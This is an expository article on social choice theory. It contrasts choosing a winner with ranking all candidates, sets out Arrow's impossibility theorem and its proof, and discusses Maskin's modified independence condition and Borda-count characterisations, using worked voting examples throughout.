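# Ranking all the candidates or only choosing a winner: social welfare functions and what a full ranking is worth

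## What is the difference between choosing a winner and ranking every candidate?

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into a collective decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, pioneered the field and defended rival ways of counting votes. Its modern form dates from 1950, when the American economist Kenneth Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, went beyond particular methods and asked what any possible method could achieve.

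A social choice function is a rule that takes the voters' preferences and returns a winner. A social welfare function takes the same preferences and ranks all the candidates from first to last. A winner is enough for a town that needs one mayor, but a hiring panel can use the rest of the order if its favourite turns the job down.

### The two functions in symbols

Suppose there are n voters and a set A of m candidates, and each voter ranks all the candidates from best to worst, without ties. The list of these rankings, one per voter, is the profile. Write L(A) for the set of all strict rankings of A. It has m! members, so six when there are three candidates. If ≻ᵢ is the ranking of voter i, a profile is

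P = (≻₁, ≻₂, …, ≻ₙ), a member of L(A)ⁿ.

Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, defines a social choice function as a function

f : L(A)ⁿ → 2^A ∖ {∅},

where 2^A is the set of all subsets of A. In words, f gives a non-empty set of candidates for every possible profile. Usually the set has one member, the winner. If it has more, those candidates tie, and a group that can only take one of them needs some further device, such as drawing lots.

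A social welfare function has the same input and a different output:

F : L(A)ⁿ → R(A),

where R(A) is the set of rankings of A in which candidates may share a place. "Ranking" has an exact meaning here, which Arrow fixes with two axioms. For any two candidates x and y, either x stands at least as high as y or y stands at least as high as x, so every pair is comparable. And if x stands at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x stands at least as high as z. Two candidates tie when each stands at least as high as the other. (Arrow lets the voters have ties in their own rankings as well. Strict ballots are a simplification that much of the later literature makes.) The names vary a little. Grossi calls F a "social preference function" and adds that "social welfare function" is the more common term.

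With three candidates, a social choice function f has seven possible outputs: three single winners, three two-way ties and one three-way tie. A social welfare function F has thirteen possible rankings. Six have no ties, three have two candidates tied for first, three have two tied for last, and one has all three tied. Each single winner is compatible with three of the thirteen, which differ only in how they order the two losers. This number grows quickly as candidates are added. With ten candidates, 362,880 strict rankings have the same candidate on top.

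Ties can also be represented as ties between whole rankings. In *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, Young and Levenglick (1977) do this with what they call a preference function, which outputs a set of strict rankings, meaning rankings in which no two candidates share a place. The set normally contains one ranking, but it contains several when they tie with one another.

A set of rankings can express results that a single ranking with ties cannot. Suppose one voter ranks the candidates x, y, z and another ranks them y, z, x. They disagree about x and y and about x and z, but both prefer y to z. Under the conditions that Young and Levenglick attach to majority comparisons, a preference function has to return three rankings for this profile: x, y, z; y, x, z; and y, z, x. So x can go anywhere, while y stays above z. A single ranking would have to tie x with both y and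 z, and transitivity would then tie y with z, although both voters think y is better.

### Ranked ballots and ranked results

Ranked ballots and ranked results are different things, and an election can have either without the other. In an ordinary plurality election, each voter marks a single name, yet the vote totals put all the candidates in an order of finish. Formally, plurality is still a function of the profile of voters' rankings, but it uses only each voter's first choice.

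Voters in Ireland and Australia number the candidates in order of preference, but they want the count to tell them who has won a seat. Arrow remarked that all actual election procedures derive a winner from lists of preferences, and that most do not need the entire list. Voters can therefore rank the candidates without anyone computing a ranking for the electorate. Whether a method is a social choice function or a social welfare function depends entirely on its output.

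### One set of ballots, two winners

The four best-known ways of finding a winner are easiest to compare on a single profile. The one used here has 100 voters and three candidates, T, C and B.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | T | C | B |
| 34 | B | C | T |
| 13 | C | T | B |
| 13 | C | B | T |

T and B could be the candidates of two opposing camps, and C a compromise between them. Only 26 voters put C first, but nobody puts C last.

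Plurality counts first places and nothing else. T has 40, B has 34 and C has 26, so T wins.

Instant runoff repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places and passes that candidate's ballots to their next choice. C goes out first, and 13 of its 26 ballots pass to T and 13 to B, which leaves T with 53 and B with 47. T wins again, this time with a majority. Grossi presents the same method under the name single transferable vote, but continues until every candidate has been removed, and the last one removed wins. The winner is the same, because a candidate with more than half of the ballots can never have the fewest first places.

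On each ballot, the Borda count gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below them. With three candidates, a first place earns two points, a second earns one and a third earns none. C wins with 2 × 26 + 74 = 126 points, followed by T with 2 × 40 + 13 = 93 and B with 2 × 34 + 13 = 81.

Although plurality and Borda disagree here, both are positional scoring rules. Each place on a ballot earns a fixed number of points, and the highest total wins. Sports competitions often use such rules. Grossi gives the example of the Formula One championship, where each race's finishing order counts as a ballot, and where from 1991 to 2002 the first six places earned 10, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. If a first place among T, C and B earns one point, a second place s points and a third place nothing, T's total is 40 + 13s and C's is 26 + 74s. Plurality sets s at 0 and Borda, after rescaling, sets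 it at one half. T beats C only when a second place is worth less than 14/61, or about 0.23, of a first place.

Pairwise majority drops points altogether and compares the candidates two at a time:

- C beats T by 60 to 40
- C beats B by 66 to 34
- T beats B by 53 to 47

C is the Condorcet winner, meaning that C beats every other candidate by pairwise majority. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also counts a candidate who ties with some rivals but loses to none, which Grossi would call a weak Condorcet winner.) Plurality and instant runoff both elect T, who would lose to C by twenty votes in a two-way race.

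A candidate's Borda score can be computed from these pairwise figures by adding up the number of voters who prefer that candidate to each rival, so C's 126 is 60 + 66. Even so, the Borda count does not always elect the Condorcet winner when there is one. Grossi gives the example of a stylised American presidential election in which, per hundred voters, 49 rank the candidates Gore, Bush, Nader, Buchanan; 48 rank them Bush, Buchanan, Gore, Nader; two rank them Nader, Gore, Bush, Buchanan; and one ranks them Buchanan, Bush, Gore, Nader. Gore beats Bush by 51 to 49 and beats the other two as well. But the Borda count elects Bush, by 246 points to 200, largely because the 48 Bush voters rank Buchanan between Bush and Gore, which gives Bush two points more than Gore on each of their ballots instead of one.

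Pairwise majority has a worse problem, because a Condorcet winner need not exist. Suppose a third of the voters rank x, y, z, a third rank y, z, x and a third rank z, x, y. Then two thirds prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x. Condorcet discovered this cycle, and Arrow opens his paper with it. Someone who only wants a winner can adopt a convention to handle the cycle. Grossi defines a "Condorcet rule" that elects the Condorcet winner when there is one and otherwise declares all the candidates tied. The difficulty is more basic for someone who wants a ranking, because the majority comparisons break the second of Arrow's axioms and so do not form a ranking. Any social welfare function has to overrule at least one of the three majorities.

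### Turning one kind of rule into the other

Any social welfare function can be turned into a social choice function by choosing the top-ranked candidate and ignoring the rest of the ranking. *Nash without Numbers* (2026), which applies voting theory to games, defines the conversion this way, with several winners if several candidates share the top rank. Young and Levenglick's preference functions can return several tied rankings, so a candidate wins if at least one of those rankings puts that candidate first. Under this rule, the two voters who disagreed about where to put x elect both x and y.

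The opposite conversion is possible too. Grossi describes one version of it. Apply f to the profile and give the winner first place. Strike the winner from every ballot, apply the rule to what remains, and give the new winner second place. Carry on until there are no candidates left. If P|X stands for the profile with every candidate outside X struck out, the ranking starts

f(P) ≻ f(P|A∖f(P)) ≻ …

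and tied winners at any step share a place.

Strictly speaking, this construction uses more than f, because f is defined for one fixed set of candidates and the second step needs a decision about a smaller set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an aggregation rule in the mathematical sense maps inputs to outputs for one fixed decision problem, and that such a mapping is harder to extend to new cases than a set of instructions is. Plurality comes with instructions ("count the first places") that work for any number of candidates. But a table that only listed the winner for every possible profile of T, C and B would not show who should win between C and B alone.

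*Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (2022) compares three ways to get a ranking from a scoring rule: ordering the candidates by their totals, removing a winner each round, and removing a loser each round. These can produce different rankings, even on the hundred ballots above.

A ranking built from a social choice function by repeated choice has the original winner at the top. But keeping only the winner from a social welfare function and then trying to rebuild the ranking may not recover the original order, because different rankings can have the same winner. The order of the losers is extra information, and somebody has to decide how to produce it. Arrow thought this order was worth having because some alternatives might turn out to be unavailable when it was time to choose.

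### The older meaning of "social welfare function"

Arrow borrowed his term from economists who used it for something else, and many economists still do. Abram Bergson introduced the idea in 1938 and Paul Samuelson developed it in 1947. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, write the Bergson–Samuelson function as

E : X → ℝ,

where X is a set of economic allocations (a complete account of who gets which goods) and E attaches a number to each of them. Only the order of the numbers matters. E is a judgement about which states of society are better than which others, and nobody has to vote for it to exist.

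Fleurbaey and Mongin give an example that uses only individuals' preferences. It takes a fixed bundle of goods as a yardstick and finds, for each person, the fraction of that bundle they would consider exactly as good as what an allocation gives them. The value of the allocation is the smallest of these fractions, so it depends only on the person who is worst off by this measure.

Arrow's function takes a whole profile as input and returns an ordering of the kind that a Bergson–Samuelson function expresses in numbers. Arrow described it as a way of choosing which function of Bergson's type should apply, though he thought the formal difference between the two was not very important.

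Samuelson thought the difference between Arrow's social welfare function and Bergson's mattered a great deal. In 1967 he proposed calling Arrow's version a "Constitutional Function", and argued that Bergson needed only one of the 2,197 possible patterns of individual orderings, whichever one a society happened to have. (Three people can each rank three alternatives in thirteen ways, allowing ties, which gives 13³ = 2,197 profiles.) On this view, Arrow's theorem does not apply to Bergson's function, because the theorem concerns a rule that must handle many profiles.

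Fleurbaey and Mongin agree with Samuelson that Arrow's result leaves the Bergson–Samuelson function unharmed, but they think he gave the wrong reason. Since Bergson's approach is meant to apply to any society, one can collect its verdicts for all possible profiles into a single rule, which has the same form as F. The disagreement is about whether the orderings for different profiles must be consistent with one another. Bergson and Samuelson did not require this. Arrow required that if two profiles agree on how every individual compares x and y, the two social orderings must also agree on x and y, and his impossibility theorem depends on that requirement.

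## What does Arrow's theorem require of a function that ranks all candidates?

Arrow set five conditions on a social welfare function and proved that, with three or more candidates, no function meets all five. The proof covers every possible rule for turning ballots into a ranking, including rules nobody has thought of yet.

### The five conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their modern form. As before, x ≻ᵢ y means that voter i ranks x above y. In the group's ranking F(P), x ≻ y means that x stands above y, and x ≿ y means that x stands at least as high as y. With strict ballots, the conditions are:

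- Unrestricted domain: F has a result for every profile P in L(A)ⁿ.
- Social ordering: every F(P) is complete (x ≿ y or y ≿ x) and transitive (if x ≿ y and y ≿ z, then x ≿ z).
- The Pareto principle: if x ≻ᵢ y for every voter i, then x ≻ y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): if every voter orders x and y the same way in P as in P′, then F(P) and F(P′) order x and y the same way.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter k such that, for every profile and every pair of candidates, x ≻ₖ y implies x ≻ y.

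Arrow's theorem requires the function to produce a proper ranking from any set of ballots. If all the voters prefer one candidate to another, the function must rank the preferred candidate higher. It must order each pair of candidates using only the voters' opinions about that pair, and it must not simply copy one voter's ranking.

Arrow defended unrestricted domain by arguing that a group picks its voting method before it knows how people will vote. If the group knows something about their preferences in advance, the method only has to handle the preferences that are possible. For example, if several people are dividing a pie and each cares only about the size of their own slice, the method never has to handle someone who wants a smaller slice.

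Arrow made social ordering part of the definition of "social welfare function" rather than listing it as a separate condition. At first he defended it as a requirement of rational choice. The economist James Buchanan objected that this treats a group as if it were a person. In the second edition of his book, Arrow gave a different reason: a group's final choice should not depend on the sequence of choices that leads to it. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A group that first chooses from {A, B} and from {B, C}, and then between the two winners, ends up with A. If it starts with {A, C} and {B, C} instead, it ends up with B.

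Arrow thought the Pareto principle was beyond debate, "except perhaps on a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". But Amartya Sen later showed that the principle, combined with unrestricted domain, can conflict with letting each person decide some private matter.

IIA compares the rankings F produces from two different sets of ballots for the same candidates. Local independence is a separate condition that concerns the removal of the first-placed or last-placed candidate.

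Majority vote meets all five conditions when there are only two candidates, so the conditions conflict only when there are three or more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kenneth May showed in 1952 that majority vote is the only rule for two alternatives that handles every profile, treats the voters alike, treats the alternatives alike, and responds positively to votes, so that a tie breaks in favour of whichever side gains a voter.

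### The proof

Most published proofs take the same two steps, according to Cato, who offers an alternative. These proofs track groups of voters who can force a result. Goldman's *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (1998) reproduces Sen's version, which uses two definitions. A group G is decisive for x against y if x ≻ y whenever everyone in G ranks x above y, whatever the other voters do. G is almost decisive for x against y if x ≻ y whenever everyone in G ranks x above y and everyone else ranks y above x. Being almost decisive is the weaker property because it covers only one pattern of votes.

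A dictator is a single voter who is decisive for every candidate against every other. The Pareto principle makes the whole electorate decisive in this way, and the proof shrinks that group, keeping it decisive, until one voter is left.

The first step, the field expansion lemma, shows that power over one pair of candidates spreads to all pairs. Suppose G is almost decisive for x against y, and let z be any third candidate. Take any profile in which everyone in G ranks x above z. Now move y, leaving every voter's order of x and z alone. Voters in G put y between x and z, and all the others put y above both. By unrestricted domain, F has a result for this new profile, and the result must look like this:

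1. x ≻ y, because G is almost decisive for x against y and everyone outside G ranks y above x.
2. y ≻ z, by the Pareto principle, because every voter ranks y above z.
3. x ≻ z, by transitivity.
4. x ≻ z in the original profile too, by IIA, because no voter's order of x and z has changed.

So G is decisive for x against z. A similar argument replaces x instead of y. In any profile where everyone in G ranks z above y, we can move x so that the voters in G rank it between the two and all the others rank it below both. Then z ≻ x by the Pareto principle and x ≻ y because G is almost decisive, so z ≻ y by transitivity. By IIA, z ≻ y in the original profile too, so G is decisive for z against y.

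Each of these moves changes one member of the pair. It takes at most three moves to get from "x against y" to any other pair, including "y against x". A group that is almost decisive over one pair is therefore decisive over every pair.

The second step, the group contraction lemma, shows that a decisive group with at least two members contains a smaller decisive group. To prove this, we split G into two parts, G₁ and G₂, and use the following profile, with any further candidates at the bottom of every ballot.

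| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | x | y | z |
| G₂ | y | z | x |
| Everyone else | z | x | y |

This is Condorcet's cycle. Everyone in G ranks y above z, so y ≻ z. The group's ranking is complete, so either y ≻ x or x ≿ y.

If y ≻ x, the social ranking agrees with G₂ against everybody else, since only G₂ ranks y above x. By IIA, the same holds whenever the votes on x and y split this way, so G₂ is almost decisive for y against x. If x ≿ y, then transitivity and y ≻ z give x ≻ z. Only G₁ ranks x above z, so G₁ is almost decisive for x against z. In either case, field expansion makes that smaller group decisive over every pair.

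Repeating the contraction, starting with the whole electorate, eventually leaves a decisive group with a single member. That member is a dictator, so the function violates non-dictatorship.

The proof uses transitivity three times, once in each half of the field expansion lemma and once in the contraction. Each time, the results for two pairs of candidates determine the result for a third pair. IIA makes F decide each pair separately, and transitivity requires those decisions to be consistent, which is how a group's power to decide one pair extends to the others.

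Pairwise majority with three voters shows what happens without transitivity. Any two voters are decisive. If each row of the table is one voter, majorities put x above y and y above z. Transitivity would then require x ≻ z, although only one voter prefers x to z, and under Arrow's other conditions that voter would be a dictator. Pairwise majority instead puts z above x, which creates a cycle.

Livson and Prokopenko (2025) proved a stronger version of this in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*. If a function meets all of Arrow's conditions except transitivity, some profile gives a cycle through every candidate. With ten candidates, a cycle among three could still leave one of the other seven clearly on top, but a cycle through all ten leaves no candidate first or last. Weaker requirements on the output than a full ranking, such as choosing only a winner,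 need separate theorems.

### Which condition each method breaks

Plurality breaks IIA. On the hundred ballots for T, C and B, it ranks T, with 40 first places, above C, with 26. Suppose the 34 voters who ranked B, C, T move B to the bottom and rank C, T, B. Nobody has changed their order of C and T, but C now has 60 first places to T's 40, so plurality ranks C above T. Instant runoff breaks IIA on the same two profiles, because it removes C first on the old ballots and elects C on the new ones.

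The economist Eric Maskin concedes in a footnote to *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2024) that plurality also breaks the Pareto principle. If every voter ranks the candidates w, x, y, then x and y tie with no first places, although every voter prefers x to y. This flaw matters only to someone who reads the vote totals as a ranking. It never affects the winner, because a candidate with no first places cannot win.

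The Borda count always gives a ranking, because it orders the candidates by their total points. It also respects unanimity, since a voter who prefers x to y gives x more points. It fails IIA. In Maskin's example, 45 voters rank x, z, y and 55 rank y, x, z. Maskin gives 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second and 1 for a third, which raises every candidate's total by the same amount compared with 2, 1, 0.

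| Candidate | 45 rank x, z, y; 55 rank y, x, z | 45 rank x, y, z; 55 rank y, x, z |
|---|---|---|
| x | 3 × 45 + 2 × 55 = 245 | 3 × 45 + 2 × 55 = 245 |
| y | 1 × 45 + 3 × 55 = 210 | 2 × 45 + 3 × 55 = 255 |
| z | 2 × 45 + 1 × 55 = 145 | 1 × 45 + 1 × 55 = 100 |

The first set of ballots gives the ranking x, y, z. When the 45 voters swap y and z, y gains 45 points and overtakes x, even though those 45 still prefer x to y and the other 55 still prefer y to x.

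Pairwise majority satisfies IIA by construction, and it also satisfies the Pareto principle and non-dictatorship. It fails social ordering whenever the majorities form a cycle. Maskin describes the same failure as a violation of unrestricted domain, because he doesn't count pairwise majority as a social welfare function on profiles that produce cycles.

Duncan Black showed in 1948 that pairwise majority always gives a ranking, without cycles, if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the candidates can be placed along a line, such as from left to right, so that every voter likes them less and less moving away from a favourite in either direction. The hundred ballots for T, C and B are single-peaked, with C in the middle. Although the number of voters is even, no pair is tied, so pairwise majority still gives the ranking C, T,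 B.

Each of Arrow's conditions is therefore doing something. Remove any one of them and some rule meets the rest:

| Rule | What it breaks |
|---|---|
| Pairwise majority, on single-peaked profiles with an odd number of voters | Unrestricted domain |
| Pairwise majority, on all profiles | Social ordering |
| All candidates always tied | The Pareto principle |
| The Borda count | IIA |
| A fixed voter's own ranking | Non-dictatorship |

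Few people would want to give up the Pareto principle or accept a dictator, so the debate over rules that rank the candidates for every possible set of ballots is about whether to require independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

### The case for IIA

The best practical argument for IIA is that it protects elections from spoilers. Arrow's framework has a fixed list of candidates, so Maskin represents a candidate who stays out of the race as one whom every voter ranks last. A candidate is then a spoiler if moving that candidate from the bottom to the top of some voters' ballots reverses the result between two others. On the hundred ballots, B spoils the election for C. With B at the bottom of every ballot, C beats T by 60 to 40, but when 34 voters move B to the top, T wins.

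Maskin's example is loosely based on the 2016 Republican primaries. Suppose 40% of voters rank the candidates Trump, Kasich, Rubio, 35% rank them Kasich, Trump, Rubio, and 25% rank them Rubio, Kasich, Trump. Trump wins under plurality even though 60% prefer Kasich to Trump, because Rubio takes first places that would otherwise go to Kasich. If Rubio's supporters moved him to the bottom of their ballots, Kasich would have 60% of the first places, and almost any sensible rule would rank him above Trump. Under IIA, such a rule must also rank Kasich above Trump on the original ballots.

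Arrow's own arguments for IIA were different and have held up less well. He imagined a candidate who dies after the votes are in, and argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on how voters felt about the dead candidate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, in this story the voters' preferences stay the same while the list of available candidates changes. IIA concerns cases where the preferences change and the list stays the same. Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused his condition with another one, though Bordes and Tideman later defended him.

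In 1963 Arrow added that nobody can observe people's preferences about unavailable options. Gerry Mackie replies that the "irrelevant" alternatives in IIA include available ones. In the American presidential election of 2000, for example, IIA prevents voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln from affecting whether Gore or Bush ranks higher, which seems right. But it also excludes their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot.

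Another argument for IIA concerns dishonest voting. Iain McLean holds that without IIA there is "gross manipulability", and Maskin's Borda example illustrates the danger if one reads it in reverse. Suppose 45 voters really prefer x to y to z, and the other 55 prefer y to x to z. If everyone votes honestly, y beats x by 255 to 245. If the 45 dishonestly rank z above y, x wins by 245 to 210. The 55 can do the same to x by voting y, z, x. If both groups do this, y gets 210, z gets 200 and x gets 190, so z finishes ahead of x even though every voter considers z the worst candidate.

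### Maskin's reply

Maskin accepts the argument about spoilers but thinks IIA is much stronger than it needs to be. In the Borda example, z takes no first places from anyone. The fact that 45 voters put z between x and y may be a sign that they care a lot about the difference between x and y. IIA prevents a voting method from using that information.

Inferring strength of feeling from position requires an assumption. Suppose an outside observer knows nothing that would distinguish the candidates, so that shuffling a voter's utilities among them gives an equally likely case. Take any three levels of utility, r > t > s. If the voter ranks x, z, y, the gap between x and y is r − s. If the voter ranks x, y, z, the gap is r − t, which is smaller. Both cases are equally likely for every choice of r, t and s, so the expected gap between x and y is larger when z is between them. The observer can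 infer nothing further from the ballots, and so cannot tell whether the expected gap is larger when z is above both x and y or below both.

Maskin does not suggest asking voters directly how strongly they feel. Nobody could check the answers, and voters would have a reason to exaggerate even with two candidates.

The replacement for IIA is modified independence, or MIIA. Maskin (2020) had proposed a similar condition in *A modified version of Arrow's IIA condition*. Let dᵢ(x, y) be the number of places by which voter i ranks x above y, with a minus sign if y is above x. With three candidates it can be 2, 1, −1 or −2. MIIA requires the group to order x and y the same way in any two profiles where each voter's dᵢ(x, y) is the same. The group's order can therefore depend on the sizes of these numbers as well as their signs, whereas IIA lets it depend only on the signs.

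Pairwise majority and the Borda count look very similar in this notation:

- Pairwise majority: x ≻ y when Σ sign dᵢ(x, y) > 0
- Borda count: x ≻ y when Σ dᵢ(x, y) > 0

In Maskin's example, the Borda sum is 45 × 2 − 55 × 1 = 35 when z is in the middle and 45 × 1 − 55 × 1 = −10 when z is at the bottom.

Plurality and instant runoff violate even the weaker condition, MIIA. When the 34 supporters of B moved B from the top of their ballots to the bottom, C stayed one place above T, yet both methods reversed the order of C and T. MIIA allows such a reversal only if a third candidate moves into or out of the gap between the two. *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025), an approving Marginal Revolution blog post about Maskin's paper, therefore proposes the more memorable name "middle IIA".

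### From modified independence to the Borda count

Maskin combines MIIA and unrestricted domain with four further axioms and a technical condition:

- Anonymity: swapping ballots between voters changes nothing.
- Neutrality: renaming the candidates on every ballot renames them in the result and changes nothing else.
- Positive responsiveness: if x rises relative to y on some ballots, x does not fall relative to y in the result, and if the two were tied and some voters have switched from y to x, x moves ahead.
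- Ranking consistency: if several separate groups of voters each produce the same strict ranking, the candidate at the top of it is also at the top when the groups vote together.
- Continuity: if x stands at least as high as y in every one of a series of profiles that approach some limit, x stands at least as high as y at the limit too.

The theorem is that a social welfare function meets all of these conditions if and only if it is the Borda count. The conditions also imply the Pareto principle and non-dictatorship.

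The core of the proof uses only profiles made up of the three rankings in Condorcet's cycle: x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. Suppose a third of the voters hold each ranking and F puts x above y. Renaming x as y, y as z and z as x gives the same profile with the ballots held by different voters, so by anonymity and neutrality F must also put y above z. By the same reasoning, F must put z above x, which would create a cycle, so x and y must tie.

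Candidate x is one place above y in the rankings x, y, z and z, x, y, and two places below y in y, z, x. Under MIIA, the first two rankings count the same when comparing x with y. So x and y tie whenever those two rankings together have two thirds of the voters, however those voters are split between them. By positive responsiveness, x is above y exactly when their combined share p is greater than two thirds. The Borda count has the same threshold, because p × 1 > (1 − p) × 2 when p > 2/3.

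For other profiles where the Borda count ties x and y, Maskin shows that one can split the electorate into balanced parts, adjusting z only in ways that, under MIIA, don't affect how F ranks x and y. F must then tie x and y in each part and, by ranking consistency and continuity, in the whole electorate.

### How much the result settles

Later work has changed the list of axioms but supports the main conclusion. For three candidates, Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules that satisfy MIIA, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness and the Pareto principle, and are still far from the Borda count. Maskin prints one of Gendler's rules. Let b₂ and b₁ be the shares of voters who rank x two places and one place above y, and b₋₂ and b₋₁ the shares who rank y above x by the same distances. Then x ≻ y when

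(6 + b₂ + b₋₁)(2b₂ − b₋₁) + (6 + b₁ + b₋₂)(b₁ − 2b₋₂) > 0.

If the two long factors were always equal, Gendler's rule would be the Borda count. But suppose 39% of voters put x two places above y, 41% put y one place above x, and 20% put y two places above x. The Borda count narrowly favours y, while Gendler's rule narrowly favours x. Ranking consistency is the only one of Maskin's axioms that excludes Gendler's rule, so it cannot be dropped when there are three candidates.

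Gendler (2024), in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, proves that with four or more candidates and a finite electorate, only three rules satisfy unrestricted domain, MIIA, anonymity and neutrality: the Borda count, the Borda count with its ranking reversed, and the rule that always ties all the candidates. The Pareto principle rules out the last two. Ranking consistency and continuity are no longer needed.

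Maskin's proof also assumes a continuum of voters, so that exact ties can occur, and he leaves the case of finite electorates open. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finite electorates by adding an axiom that limits the effect of a small change in voters' preferences.

The mathematics seems sound, but it is less clear that MIIA deserves the role Maskin gives it. He presented the result in a talk called *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem* (2024), but the Borda count still violates IIA, and Arrow's theorem still holds. Maskin's resolution requires less than Arrow did, and it appeals only to someone who thinks that MIIA keeps what was good about IIA.

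Protection against spoilers was supposed to be the main thing it kept, but Maskin counts a candidate as a spoiler only if the damage comes from voters who rank that candidate first. In the earlier example, 45 voters rank x, z, y and 55 rank y, x, z. Without z in the race, y beats x by 55 to 45. With z in the race, x wins under the Borda count, even though 55% of voters rank y first. A losing candidate has changed the winner, which is what most people mean by a spoiler, but z doesn't meet Maskin's definition because no voter ranks z first. Since z is directly below x on every ballot, the party behind x could bring this about on purpose by nominating a second, slightly less attractive candidate of the same kind, a tactic that hurts a party under plurality.

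This also weakens the inference about strength of feeling. If z is on the ballot because x's party wanted a candidate in that position, the gap between x and y on 45 ballots is evidence of little except the party's good planning. Maskin would answer that a society chooses its voting method long before it knows who will stand, and at that point has no reason to treat the candidates differently. That describes the choice fairly, but a society can also foresee that parties will respond to whatever method it adopts.

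Comparing gaps between voters goes a step further than comparing them within one voter's ranking. The Borda count lets one voter who puts x two places above y cancel two voters who put y one place above x. Arrow thought that adding up different people's utilities made no sense. Maskin notes that none of the axioms mentions comparisons between people and that the trade-off emerges from all of them together. Someone who shares Arrow's doubts could take this as a reason to examine the axioms more closely.

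The result also rules out methods that follow pairwise majority whenever the majorities form a ranking, such as the Kemeny ranking, which minimises total swap distance to the ballots. The Kemeny ranking meets ranking consistency, and according to Maskin, MIIA is what separates the Borda count from all the other standard methods. On profiles drawn from Condorcet's cycle, under the axioms, x ranks above y only if more than two thirds of voters prefer x to y, so x ranks below y even when 60% prefer x. People who believe that a clear majority between two candidates should normally settle their order will probably give up MIIA rather than accept that.

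All of this concerns functions that rank every candidate. In an earlier draft, Maskin adapted the axioms to the Borda count as a method of choosing only a winner, but he covered only rules whose boundary between "x above y" and "y above x" is linear or polynomial. It is unknown whether the Borda count is still the only possibility without that restriction.

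## Are the impossibility results milder when only a winner is wanted?

Arrow's theorem concerns functions that rank every candidate, so it doesn't apply to a town that elects a mayor once from a fixed list. But if the town's choices from different lists have to be consistent with one another, most of the difficulty returns, even if the town never ranks the candidates. Dishonest voting is a separate problem, and it is slightly harder to deal with when choosing a winner than when ranking everyone.

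### Does a group need an ordering?

The Public Choice Society (2024) describes Arrow's question as whether individual orderings can be combined into a "social" ordering that is rational in roughly the same way. In *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets* (1954), James Buchanan argued that this was the wrong question, because only individuals have values and pursue ends. On this view, a cycle among majorities is not a mistake in anyone's reasoning. Buchanan saw some good in cycles, because a losing minority can hope to join a later majority. In a later book chapter, *Individual Rationality in Social Choice* (Econlib), he and Gordon Tullock insist on specifying the decision-making unit before calling its behaviour rational.

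Arrow eventually replied that a group's choice should not depend on the path taken to it. When majorities form a cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result, and people can object to that without treating the group as a person.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow left the idea of path independence undeveloped, and Charles Plott worked it out in 1973. Plott imagined a group that divides the candidates into smaller sets, chooses from each set, and then chooses again from the candidates who got through. A method is path independent if every initial division leads to the same final choice. This matters much more to a legislature that votes on amendments in sequence than to a town that counts all its ballots once.

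### How consistent choices bring back a ranking

Let C(S) be the set of candidates a group would choose if only the members of S were available. C(S) always has at least one member, and has more if there is a tie. In Arrow's framework the group has a ranking, and C(S) contains whoever stands highest in it among the members of S. It is also possible to start with the choices and ask when they imply a ranking. They do if they meet this condition:

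If S is part of T, and C(T) contains at least one member of S, then C(S) = C(T) ∩ S.

In other words, if some candidates drop out and at least one winner remains, the remaining winners still win and nobody else does. To get a ranking from the choices, let x ≿ y mean that x is in C({x, y}). Every pair is comparable, because C({x, y}) is never empty. To prove transitivity, suppose x ≿ y and y ≿ z, and let T = {x, y, z}.

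1. If z is in C(T), then C({y, z}) = C(T) ∩ {y, z}. Since y is in C({y, z}), y is in C(T) too.
2. If y is in C(T), the same argument with {x, y} puts x in C(T).
3. So x is in C(T) whoever else is. Then C({x, z}) = C(T) ∩ {x, z}, which contains x, so x ≿ z.

A group whose choices are consistent in this sense therefore has a ranking, even if it only wanted to choose a winner. If, for every profile, it also respects unanimity and decides each pair by the votes on that pair alone, Arrow's theorem implies that it has a dictator.

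The philosopher Allan Gibbard separated the two ideas here in a paper for a 1968–69 Harvard seminar that Arrow ran with John Rawls and Amartya Sen (Weymark, 2014, *An Introduction to Allan Gibbard's Harvard Seminar Paper*). The published version, *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions* (Gibbard, 2014), calls them independence and fixity. Independence means that preferences about unavailable candidates don't affect the choice. Fixity means that a single social preference relation, which doesn't depend on who is available, determines every choice. Gibbard thinks Arrow's argument for independence undermines fixity.

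The Borda count satisfies independence but not fixity if the group recounts the points whenever the list of candidates changes. In the earlier example of 45 voters who rank x, z, y and 55 who rank y, x, z, it chooses x from {x, y, z} but y from {x, y}. Each count uses only preferences about the available candidates, so the method satisfies independence. It violates fixity because no single relation can put x on top in the first case and y on top in the second. Dropping fixity therefore makes it possible to keep independence without a dictator.

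### Allowing ties that are not transitive

Plott showed that quasi-transitive social preference is enough for path independence, so a full ranking is not required. Under quasi-transitivity, x ≻ y and y ≻ z still imply x ≻ z, but x can tie with y and y with z without x tying with z.

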